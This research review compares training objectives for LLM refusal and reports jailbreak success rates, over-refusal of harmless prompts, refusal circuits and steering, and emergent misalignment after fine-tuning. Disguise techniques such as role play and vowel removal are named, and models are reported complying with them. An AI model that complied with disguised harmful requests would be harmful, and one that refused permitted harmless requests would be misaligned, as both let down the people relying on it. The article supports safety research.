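In an experiment on three models, those trained to refuse with ORPO answered far fewer jailbreak prompts than those trained with SFT. The ORPO models were also trained on different data, so the loss may explain only part of the difference. A second study compared ORPO with other preference methods and found that its refusals generalized less well to unfamiliar harmful requests. In both studies, the models' weights stayed fixed during the test.

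### Three ways to teach refusal

Nguyen and colleagues started from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each model in three ways, updating all the weights over three passes through the data:

- SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT used answers that begin by explaining why the request is safe or harmful. GPT-4o wrote the explanations.
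- ORPO used preference pairs built from BeaverTails, with a safe answer as the chosen one and a harmful answer as the rejected one. The contrastive term had a weight of 0.1.

They then attacked the models with two sets of prompts. The first was 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection. The second came from StrongREJECT and had 60 prompts in each of seven forms: a plain request and six disguises, such as role play or text with the vowels removed. The over-refusal column gives the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model declined. The last column gives accuracy on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with a range where the paper has several values for the same model.

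| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% | – |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% | 35.5% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 31.5% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% | – |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 52.5–53.5% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 41.0–43.0% |
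| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% | – |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% | 55.5–59.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% | 64.5% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 49.5–57.0% |

On WildJailbreak, ORPO's ASR was roughly half that of plain SFT for Llama and Qwen, and less than a tenth for Gemma. These differences are much too large to come from the choice of prompts. ORPO also had the lowest ASR for every model on StrongREJECT, although its lead over SFT with reasoning is too small to be meaningful for Qwen. A summary table in the paper's appendix contradicts these results by listing SFT with reasoning as the method with the strongest reduction.

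The ORPO models were still far from secure. Llama answered about 436 of the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. Gemma answered none of the 420 StrongREJECT prompts, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the paper's confidence intervals don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

ORPO helped most against disguises that reframe a request. After plain SFT, Llama answered 65% of the role-play prompts. After SFT with reasoning, it answered between 10% and 17% of the prompts in the most effective disguises, and after ORPO it answered almost none. Written reasoning sometimes failed because the model reached the wrong conclusion. In one example, Llama decided that a request for misleading social media posts was harmless creative writing and wrote them.

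Disguises that change the spelling were harder to block. After ORPO, Qwen answered 11 of the 60 requests written without vowels (18.3%). It answered about 16 prompts in the whole StrongREJECT set, so this disguise accounts for about two thirds of its failures. The safety data consist of ordinary text, and refusals learned from them may not extend to requests that the model can decode but that look nothing like its training prompts.

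All of these attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who tries many prompts and adapts them to the model's replies would probably succeed more often, but this experiment does not show how much more often.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

After ORPO, the models refused about a third of the harmless XSTest prompts. This is a serious problem, since Gemma refused only 0.4% of them before training. But plain SFT made every model refuse even more of them, so ORPO didn't achieve its lower ASR than SFT by refusing more prompts of every kind.

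On Gemma, SFT with reasoning had an over-refusal rate of 0.8%, 31 points lower than ORPO's, but its WildJailbreak ASR was 35 points higher. The reasoning also makes answers longer and therefore more expensive.

The over-refusal figures come from fairly crude phrase matching, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of phrases is incomplete. The SFT and ORPO models learned from different sets of answers. If the refusals in one set use less standard wording, phrase matching will undercount refusals by the model trained on it.

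ORPO's MMLU scores were lower than SFT's for Llama and Gemma, and probably for Qwen, but this is weak evidence of a real loss of ability. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, and one unchanged Qwen model scored 49.5% in one run and 57.0% in another. The paper also has no scores for the pretrained models, so the loss from each method is unknown. Still, Llama scored 28.5% after ORPO, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Damage to a model could also lower its ASR, because the judge, LlamaGuard-3, only classifies replies as harmful or safe, and an attack that produces a garbled reply counts as a failure.

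### The loss was not the only difference

The ORPO and SFT models were trained on different data, although Nguyen and colleagues describe their comparison as varying only the training objective. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, and the SFT data had none, so they matched the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts with the original BeaverTails dataset, which gave a different training set of 11,179 prompts. The ORPO models saw harmful answers, marked as rejected, that the other models never saw.

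The mix of prompts probably differed as well. Only a fifth of the SFT data concerned safety, while all of the ORPO data may have, since its description mentions no Alpaca prompts. In that case, over three passes the ORPO models trained on safety examples about 33,500 times and the SFT models 12,000 times. More safety training could by itself produce more refusals, and less general training could explain the ORPO models' lower MMLU scores.

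The contrastive term has a weight of only 0.1, so the ORPO loss mostly rewards imitating the chosen answers and may not make the rejected ones any less probable. This makes it more plausible that much of the improvement over SFT comes from imitating a different and larger set of safe answers.

Running SFT on only the chosen answers from the ORPO dataset would be a simple way to separate these causes. Without that control, the experiment is evidence that ORPO with preference pairs works better than SFT on the mixed data, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the contrastive term.

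### Refusals outside the training distribution

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared ORPO with other preference methods, not with an SFT model trained for safety. They started with LLaMA-7B, an older Meta model, after SFT on general instructions, then trained it on a mix of general preference pairs and about 10,800 safety pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Each safety pair has one safe answer and one unsafe answer.

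The methods were ORPO, DPO, PPO and KTO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. The researchers measured how safely each trained model answered harmful requests without jailbreak disguises. The requests were new prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and prompts from BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, two sources not used in training.

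ORPO's safety score was 0.940 on PKU-SafeRLHF, 0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.665 on DataAdvisor, a larger drop than for any other preference method. The score averages three measures, one of which is the share of harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse. That share was close to 100% for every method, so even a model that answered every harmful request would score about 0.33. The false acceptance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, shows the differences more clearly.

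| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, without safety data | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

An ORPO model answered about 7% of harmful requests from the familiar source but half of those from DataAdvisor. The DPO model answered fewer than 3% of the DataAdvisor requests. Llama-3.1-70B judged the responses, and its verdicts on harmful requests matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time, so judge error is unlikely to explain such a gap.

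Janiak and colleagues suggest that the supervised term in ORPO's loss may be responsible. SFT teaches a model to reproduce particular answers to particular prompts, which may generalize less well than learning to prefer one kind of answer. But they didn't test this by removing the term, and their other results fit it poorly. KTO has no supervised term, yet the model trained with it also answered more than a third of the DataAdvisor requests. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen2, DPO's false acceptance rate on BeaverTails was 42.4%, not far below ORPO's 47.6%, while KTO's was 16.9%, so the ranking of the methods depends heavily on the model.

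ORPO may have been at a disadvantage because Janiak and colleagues applied it to a model that had already been through SFT. The full ORPO loss also did poorly when used this way in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments. But the first stage contained no safety data, so only ORPO directly trained the model to imitate safe answers. In a 2025 version of the paper, Janiak and colleagues say they saw no safety benefit from this.

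### How both results can hold

In both studies, ORPO produced safer models than SFT, although the SFT model in the second study was a weak baseline because it wasn't trained on safety data. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test DPO, PPO or KTO, so their results don't conflict with the finding that some of these methods can do better than ORPO.

The unfamiliar prompts in the two studies also differed from the training data in different ways. The first study trained models to refuse BeaverTails requests, then tested them on disguised requests, many of them probably on similar subjects. The second used undisguised requests from datasets with other subjects and wording. A model might learn to refuse a familiar kind of request when it is framed as fiction, yet fail to refuse an undisguised request of a kind it wasn't trained on.

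The two studies also used models of different generations and gave the contrastive term different weights, 0.1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Finding out which of these differences matters would take an experiment that trains models with all the methods on the same preference pairs and runs both kinds of test. For a developer who has preference pairs, the current evidence favours ORPO over SFT alone, but it gives no reason to expect ORPO to protect better than DPO.

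### How training separates harmful prompts from harmless ones

To refuse selectively, a model has to process harmful prompts differently from harmless ones. Researchers can look for that difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Nguyen and colleagues recorded it for 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and subtracted the averages:

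$$r^{(l)} = \bar h^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is the refusal direction at layer $l$, which points from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones. Its length, divided by the typical size of activations at that layer, indicates how far the model separates the two groups.

In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the angle between the SFT and ORPO directions grew only from 37 to 44 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.80 falling to 0.72). The contrastive term evidently changed this part of the model less than written reasoning did, as one would expect from a mostly supervised loss.

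Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, offer a theory of why preference training pulls the two groups apart. They treat the chosen prompt–answer combinations as samples from one distribution, $\mathcal{D}^+$, and the rejected ones as samples from another, $\mathcal{D}^-$. Training with a preference loss then amounts to estimating a divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. For KTO it is the total variation distance, which can be written as

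$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_{0 \le f \le 1}\;\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[f(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[f(x,y)]\Bigr)$$

Here $f$ is any rule that scores a prompt and its answer together between 0 and 1. The distance is the largest gap in average score between chosen and rejected examples that any such rule can produce.

Suppose, for example, that half the prompts are harmful. For these, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies, while for the harmless prompts the reverse holds. Half of the chosen answers and half of the rejected ones are then refusals, so a rule that looks only at the answer produces a gap of 0, while one that also considers whether the prompt is harmful can produce a gap of 1. The model can therefore reduce its loss only by representing whether a prompt is harmful.

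Now suppose the harmless prompts come with two compliant answers, one better written than the other. A rule that gives 1 to every refusal and 0 to everything else produces a gap of 0.5 regardless of the prompt. If every prompt in the data is harmful, the same rule produces the full gap of 1. The contrastive term then rewards refusal in general and does nothing to discourage over-refusal.

Experiments by Haldar and colleagues support the first part of this argument. Models trained on datasets that contrast compliance with refusal were safer, and separated safe from harmful prompts more strongly, than models trained on standard preference data. Attacks also tended to succeed less often on models with greater separation. This is a correlation, so separation might accompany robustness without causing it. Their analysis covers DPO, KTO and a related method called BCO, so extending it to ORPO is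 conjecture.

The theory explains only some of what Nguyen and colleagues found. If their ORPO data contained only BeaverTails prompts, the contrastive term gave the models little reason to answer harmless requests, so over-refusal of about 30% is unsurprising. But SFT, which has no contrastive term, produced even more over-refusal, although its data included 16,000 harmless prompts. Like ORPO, SFT also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, most strongly in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen. The researchers measured this separation on openly harmful requests, but resistance to jailbreaks depends on whether the models group disguised requests with openly harmful ones, which the researchers didn't measure.

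### Which components produce a refusal

A difference in activations doesn't show which parts of the model use it. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activations of one layer or component with those from a harmless prompt, and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. If $L$ is the score of the most probable refusal token minus that of the most probable compliance token, the effect is

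$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

For example, if $L$ is 4 for the harmful prompt, −2 for the harmless one and 1 after patching, the effect is 0.5, so the component accounts for half the difference. A negative effect means the component works against refusal.

In the five most influential layers, they applied this to attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token on its own. Researchers call the components with the strongest effects a refusal circuit. If the circuit depends on very few components, an attacker might disable it by interfering with just those.

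In Llama, the circuit became less concentrated with ORPO. After SFT, a single attention head that worked against refusal had the strongest effect, −0.33. That head's effect was −0.20 after SFT with reasoning, where one MLP had an effect of 0.90, and −0.15 after ORPO, where many MLPs contributed. Nguyen and colleagues link the head to the SFT model's weakness against role play and similar disguises.

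The other two models don't support a general link between ORPO and spread-out refusal. In Gemma, refusal was already spread evenly after SFT, with effects of 0.24 to 0.47 across the components tested, and ORPO produced the same pattern. Yet the WildJailbreak ASR was 44.2% after SFT and 3.4% after ORPO. This was the largest improvement in the experiment, and something other than the spread of the circuit must account for it. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three kinds of training.

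### Can a developer correct the refusals?

Refusals that resist attack could also resist repair, for instance when a developer wants to reduce over-refusal without retraining. Nguyen and colleagues tested this through steering, which adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the refusal direction, so a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusing and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it towards complying. They steered either whole layers or a single attention head. For whole layers, they compared "recognition" layers, where harmful and harmless prompts are furthest apart, with "execution" layers, where patching has the largest effect. The table shows results at the greatest strength they used, with ASR measured on 250 WildJailbreak prompts.

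| Model and training | Place and direction of steering | Effect | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | Recognition layers, towards refusal | ASR from 43.2% to 35.2% | 52.5% to 53.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | Recognition layers, towards refusal | ASR from 36.0% to 17.2% | 43.0% to 42.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | Layers, away from refusal | Over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% | 45.0% to 45.0% |
| Gemma, ORPO | One head, away from refusal | Over-refusal from 30.8% to 33.2% | 48.0% to 47.5% |
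| Qwen, SFT | Execution layers, towards refusal | ASR from 31.2% to 20.4% | 58.5% to 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Execution layers, towards refusal | ASR from 18.8% to 8.4% | 57.0% to 56.5% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Recognition layers, towards refusal | ASR from 16.4% to 7.6% | 49.5% to 34.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from these results and the patching that there is an "alignment trilemma". They want refusal that is spread over many components, steering towards safety that preserves general ability, and behaviour that a developer can correct with small, local edits. They argue that none of the three training methods provides all of these. In their view, SFT with reasoning is partly correctable but takes a lot of compute to run, and ORPO does not preserve general ability because it refuses too many harmless requests.

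Their ORPO results are more favourable than this. Gemma's refusals were spread over many components after ORPO, and steering left its MMLU score intact. Steering whole layers removed about a third of its over-refusal, while the WildJailbreak ASR rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%, or two more prompts out of 250. Over-refusal is a defect, but it isn't evidence that steering damages general ability. Qwen could also be corrected after ORPO. Steering its execution layers more than halved the ASR with almost no loss of accuracy, a larger proportional improvement than the same steering achieved after SFT.

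The case against ORPO therefore depends on counting only single-component edits as local. Steering one head failed to reduce over-refusal in the ORPO version of Gemma, but it did little for the SFT version either. In Llama, the single-head test broke the model even at $\alpha = 0$, when nothing is added. In one example, the model only repeated the question. This points to a problem with the intervention software rather than the circuit. Steering whole layers failed in Llama under all three training methods, and MMLU accuracy fell to 4% or less at a moderate strength.

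Part of the trilemma also follows from its definitions. If many components contribute about equally to a refusal, changing one of them can't have much effect, so a fully spread-out circuit can rarely be corrected through a single component. Developers don't need to correct it that way if they can steer a few layers or retrain the model. Anyone else who has the weights can retrain it too, and spreading refusal over more components doesn't guarantee protection, because training can adjust all of them at once.

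## Does the objective protect refusals when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data?

The objective may protect refusals, but the evidence is thin. To test this, researchers take a model that already refuses harmful requests, fine-tune it on harmless data, and then try jailbreak prompts on it. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six objectives in January 2026 and found that ORPO had the lowest attack success after long training runs. Its lead was small, and it reduced accuracy on the task. The ORPO models had also seen unsafe answers marked as rejected, while the SFT models had not.

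### Six objectives for the same task

Vennemeyer and colleagues kept the tasks and optimisation settings the same and varied the objective. Three of the six were SFT, DPO and ORPO. The other three modify SFT:

- Conditional fine-tuning adds a marker to the prompt that tells the model which kind of answer follows, so that it learns to produce each kind on cue.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to training prompts that asks for a behaviour the developer does not want. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.
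- KL-regularised tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities.

Inoculation prompting, which requests an unwanted trait in the training prompts, may keep a model from showing that trait later when the request is absent. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction in every training prompt to speak Spanish. When the model was later asked other questions without the instruction, it answered in English, often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

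The loss for KL-regularised tuning is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. Suppose that model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6 and a single alternative 0.4, and training raises the correct one to 0.9. The supervised loss on the token falls by 0.41 and the divergence rises from 0 to 0.23. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty cancels only 0.02 of the gain. At $\lambda = 5$ it would be 1.13, so the total loss would rise and the model would stay closer to its starting point.

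Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compute this penalty on the training examples, so it needs no extra data. On a set of mathematics problems, the penalty keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model. It protects refusals only indirectly, through the weights that both kinds of answer share.

Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA on four datasets: GSM8K, legal reasoning, cybersecurity advice, and engineering questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level collection. Training budgets ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. Most of the results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with some repeated on a Gemma model and a Qwen model. The five jailbreak types were Happy-to-Help, Do Anything Now, Zulu Translation, Role-Play, and Wikipedia, and a StrongREJECT classifier graded the replies.

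### ORPO's results at large budgets

At small training budgets, the objectives differed in task accuracy, with ORPO relatively weak, but hardly differed in ASR. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that as training went on, vulnerability grew with SFT and DPO, while ORPO slowed or reversed the growth. They saw a similar pattern with Gemma on GSM8K.

After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, the Llama model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the test problems. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 9.3% and 73.5%. ORPO therefore stopped about six more attacks per thousand but solved 135 fewer problems per thousand. On these figures, inoculation prompting is the better choice, and Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend it as a practical default.

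ORPO did better on a second measure, persona drift, which is a change in a model's apparent character unrelated to the task. The test consists of questions about three "dark" personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and the score is the average probability that the model gives the answer typical of the trait. Most changes were within the margin of error until the budget reached 400,000 tokens. Beyond that, SFT raised the score most. ORPO and KL-regularised tuning showed no measurable drift at any budget.

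Inoculation prompting gave results close to those of SFT on this measure, although the paper later says that it reduced the drift. Scores on tests of gender bias, truthfulness and toxicity stayed largely stable under most objectives, so the change was confined to a narrow set of questions.

A higher score on these questions doesn't necessarily mean a darker character. If a model rejects a psychopathic statement with near certainty and its answers then become less certain in general, the probability that it agrees with the statement rises. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. When researchers asked models the same personality questions repeatedly, a measure of the answers' stability fell by an average of 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, which is harmless, and by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The harmless training mostly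 made answers vary slightly around the same value. Vennemeyer and colleagues could check for this by measuring the answers' uncertainty as well as their average.

### Do the averages support the claim?

The paper's abstract says that ORPO and KL-regularised tuning substantially reduce the growth in vulnerability, while SFT and DPO increase it. Its table of averages supports this only for ORPO. The mean attack success rate on GSM8K is 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT, 9.1% for DPO and 11.5% for KL-regularised tuning. KL-regularised tuning therefore has the worst average of the four, though it may look better at the largest budget, which an average can hide. On the other three datasets the confidence intervals overlap, so the table doesn't establish a lead for ORPO there.

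The KL penalty may have had so little effect on ASR because its weight was too small. Vennemeyer and colleagues set the weight to 0.001, a hundredth of the value that Kaczér and colleagues chose after trying several. In the one-token example, this would cancel 0.0002 of a gain of 0.41. The effective weight would be much larger if the code sums the divergence over a whole answer while averaging the supervised loss. If it doesn't, the method was nearly the same as plain SFT, which makes its lack of persona drift harder to explain.

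GSM8K is also a mild test for this model. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data and then gave them openly harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the requests. Across three runs on GSM8K and three on medical exam questions, it complied with between 0.3% and 1.4%. Across nine runs on general instruction data, the range was 34% to 59%.

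Fine-tuning on GSM8K did almost no damage to Llama's refusals of plain requests, so a better objective had little to prevent. Jailbreak prompts might expose damage that plain requests miss, but a comparison on general instruction data would give the objectives much more room to differ. A different model would too, since fine-tuning on GSM8K raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.

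Chance differences between training runs could also matter. Cao and colleagues repeated each LoRA run with three random seeds, and for the same model and dataset the results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals for task performance over the test questions. If they did the same for ASR, those intervals leave out variation between training runs. A typical spread of 5 points among three runs implies a standard deviation of about 3 points, so reliably detecting the 1.7-point difference between ORPO and SFT would take about fifty runs of each. The spread was much smaller for Llama on GSM8K, at least with plain requests, so fewer runs might be enough there.

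Using the same settings for every objective doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a learning rate that suits one objective may not suit another. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps often cause the safety loss that people blame on harmless data. A shared token budget can also skew the comparison. If rejected answers count towards it, an ORPO run contains fewer solved problems than an SFT run of the same size, which could lower its accuracy and also slow any damage from training on mathematics.

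It is also not entirely clear which losses the researchers used. The paper's DPO formula has no reference model, and its ORPO formula has no odds. As written, the DPO formula is close to CPO without its supervised term, and the ORPO formula is close to CPO with that term. The training code may have used the standard versions, in which case only the formulas are wrong.

### Is it the loss or the data?

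Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesize that ORPO's supervised term anchors the model to the task, while its contrastive term keeps safe and unsafe answers apart. DPO has no supervised term, so they suggest that the model's answers can shift a long way as long as the rankings stay correct. They say that their experiments don't establish a mechanism.

The supervised term alone can't be enough to protect refusals, because SFT uses only that term and its models drifted the most. Contrast alone wasn't enough either, since DPO's mean ASR was slightly above SFT's. The hypothesis therefore requires the two terms to work together. They could, because DPO can make chosen answers less probable, and a supervised term counteracts this. But the contrastive weight was only 0.05, which in the worked example for ORPO gives a downward push of about 0.02 on the rejected answer, compared with a supervised push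 of 1 on the chosen one. Such a weak push seems unlikely to keep safe and unsafe answers apart unless the rejected answers start out much more probable.

The difference in training data could also explain the result, as it could in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave ORPO and DPO unsafe answers as the rejected ones, and gave SFT none, so plain SFT lacked this information about safety. If the preferred answers in those pairs include refusals, ORPO also trains the model to imitate them, whereas DPO only trains it to rank them above the alternatives. Both this explanation and the anchoring hypothesis predict that ORPO would do better than SFT and DPO, so the published results can't distinguish between them.

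Differences in data can't explain all the findings, though. KL-regularised tuning showed no persona drift, even though it doesn't use unsafe answers. Changing the loss may therefore be enough to prevent drift, even if ORPO's lower ASR came from its data.

The missing control is SFT on the mathematics data mixed with harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. If ORPO still resisted jailbreaks better when trained with the same requests and refusals, the contrastive term would explain the difference. If both models resisted equally well, the term would be unnecessary for this purpose.

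A second control, which would need no new data, would run SFT on only the chosen answers from the original pairs, and then ORPO at several contrastive weights, to show how much the contrastive term adds. Both controls would also have to measure over-refusal.

### What added refusals can do alone

Several experiments come close to the first control, but they don't include ORPO. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) added safety examples to the fine-tuning data. The average harmfulness score was 2.37 without them, 1.48 with 150 chosen at random, and 1.19 with examples selected to be clear refusals covering many categories of harm. With 500 examples, the rate of harmful answers was 8.7% for the random choice and 7.8% for the selected one, compared with an estimated 58% without safety data. The first few hundred examples therefore produced most of the improvement, and careful selection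 added a little more.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues showing that when refusals made up about 5% of the SFT data, this was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. That result is about teaching a model to refuse, and it should be no harder to keep a model refusing if it already does.

More safety data doesn't always help. *DataRx* (2026) reports tests of different mixtures of safety data in fine-tuning on GSM8K, the dataset where ORPO had its lead. A small number of examples from the Aegis dataset cut the ASR significantly, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With BeaverTails, safety got worse as the share of supposedly safe examples rose, perhaps because many were of poor quality. A control with badly chosen refusals could therefore make ORPO look better than it is.

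### What harmless fine-tuning changes inside a model

Cao and colleagues studied why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, and their findings help show what an objective would have to protect. A model might stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but no longer acts on the distinction. To find out which, they trained probes on each original model, using simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then froze the probes and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions.

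They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The gap between harmful and harmless requests there was 97% to 113% of its original size. Just before the answer, a median of 38% of the gap remained in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the smaller this gap was (a rank correlation of −0.87).

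These probes show what information a model's activations contain, but Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change just before the answer causes the extra compliance. The probes were also less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources. On these, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the gap at the request and 46% just before the answer, so the gap shrank in both places, but more just before the answer.

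If the model still recognises harmful requests, a fine-tuning objective only has to preserve the step from recognition to the first words of a refusal. A supervised loss on a few refusal examples is well suited to this because it pushes each correct token's score up with a strength of one minus the token's probability. Suppose fine-tuning has lowered the probability of a refusal's first word to 0.3, while each later token still has a probability of 0.99. The push is then 0.7 on the first word and 0.01 on each later token, so the loss mostly corrects the word that fine-tuning made less likely.

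A KL penalty can be targeted more precisely than ORPO's contrastive term, which averages over whole answers. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) restricts the penalty to tokens that matter for safety and leaves the model free to change on other tokens. The task data in its tests includes some unsafe examples, so the results don't show the effect of harmless data alone.

### Inoculation and KL penalties in other experiments

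Nobody appears to have repeated the six-way comparison, but other researchers have tested some of the same methods on different data. Kaczér and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as subtly wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of this kind. They also measured how well the model learned two harmless tasks, arithmetic with swapped operator meanings and questions in Faroese.

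The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, averaged over the four bad datasets, and accuracy on the harmless tasks. The arithmetic column is for the hardest version of the task. The last two rows are for plain SFT with other data added, equal to 5% of the original dataset's size.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.8% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
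| SFT with KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 38.4% | 43.0% |
| SFT with random harmless chat data | 2.2% | 38.2% | 40.9% |
| SFT with selected harmless chat data | 1.0% | 38.5% | 40.3% |

At a weight of 0.1, the KL penalty worked much better than inoculation prompting. But it also stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all, since that task requires answers to which the original model assigns very low probability. It did no harm on Faroese, so how much the penalty interferes with learning depends on how far the task departs from what the model would already do. Nearly all the scores come from single runs.

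The last row bears on whether the loss or the data matters more. Kaczér and colleagues selected chat examples that misaligned models found much less predictable than the original model did. They removed the refusals, which had been making answers to general questions less coherent. Adding this small set of examples without changing the loss worked at least as well as the KL penalty on average and left the model able to learn both tasks. The main data were harmful, so the result may not apply to refusals lost through harmless training.

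Raising the KL weight reduces misaligned responses but also lowers task accuracy. In an experiment in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), SFT made a Qwen model give misaligned responses 29.6% of the time, with a task accuracy of 99.9%. A KL weight of 0.5 reduced misaligned responses only to 26.3%. A weight of 2 brought them down to 9.9% and accuracy to 91.1%, and a weight of 5 gave 3.6% and 87.6%. The KL penalty applies to every change in the model's answers, including the ones the task requires. An alternative penalty, which applies only when the model drifts beyond a set range in one monitored direction, reduced misaligned responses to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy.

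Tan and colleagues explain inoculation prompting by saying that the added instruction accounts for bad behaviour in the training data. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems contain no bad behaviour, so this does not explain why the method would protect refusals when the data are harmless. One untested possibility is that the model learns to ignore instructions to misbehave, because training rewards it for answering such prompts with ordinary, correct solutions. That might carry over to jailbreak prompts, many of which also instruct the model to misbehave. It would also explain why inoculation prompting lowered ASR without reducing persona drift, since the personality questions contain no such instruction.

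Other evidence on refusals is mixed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on code that cheats its tests and then measured compliance with harmful requests. Inoculation slightly lowered compliance in two models and raised it in a third, Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried inoculation on data without the unwanted behaviour and found no significant loss of task performance, but in one of two such cases the model became worse at following instructions.

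Inoculation can also hide a behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, against 11% without inoculation, but some harmless-looking system prompts raised the rate significantly. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the suppressed behaviour tends to return when a prompt puts the model in an internal state like the one it had during inoculated training. A test with five fixed jailbreaks could easily miss such prompts.

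### Reinforcement learning and ordinary preferences

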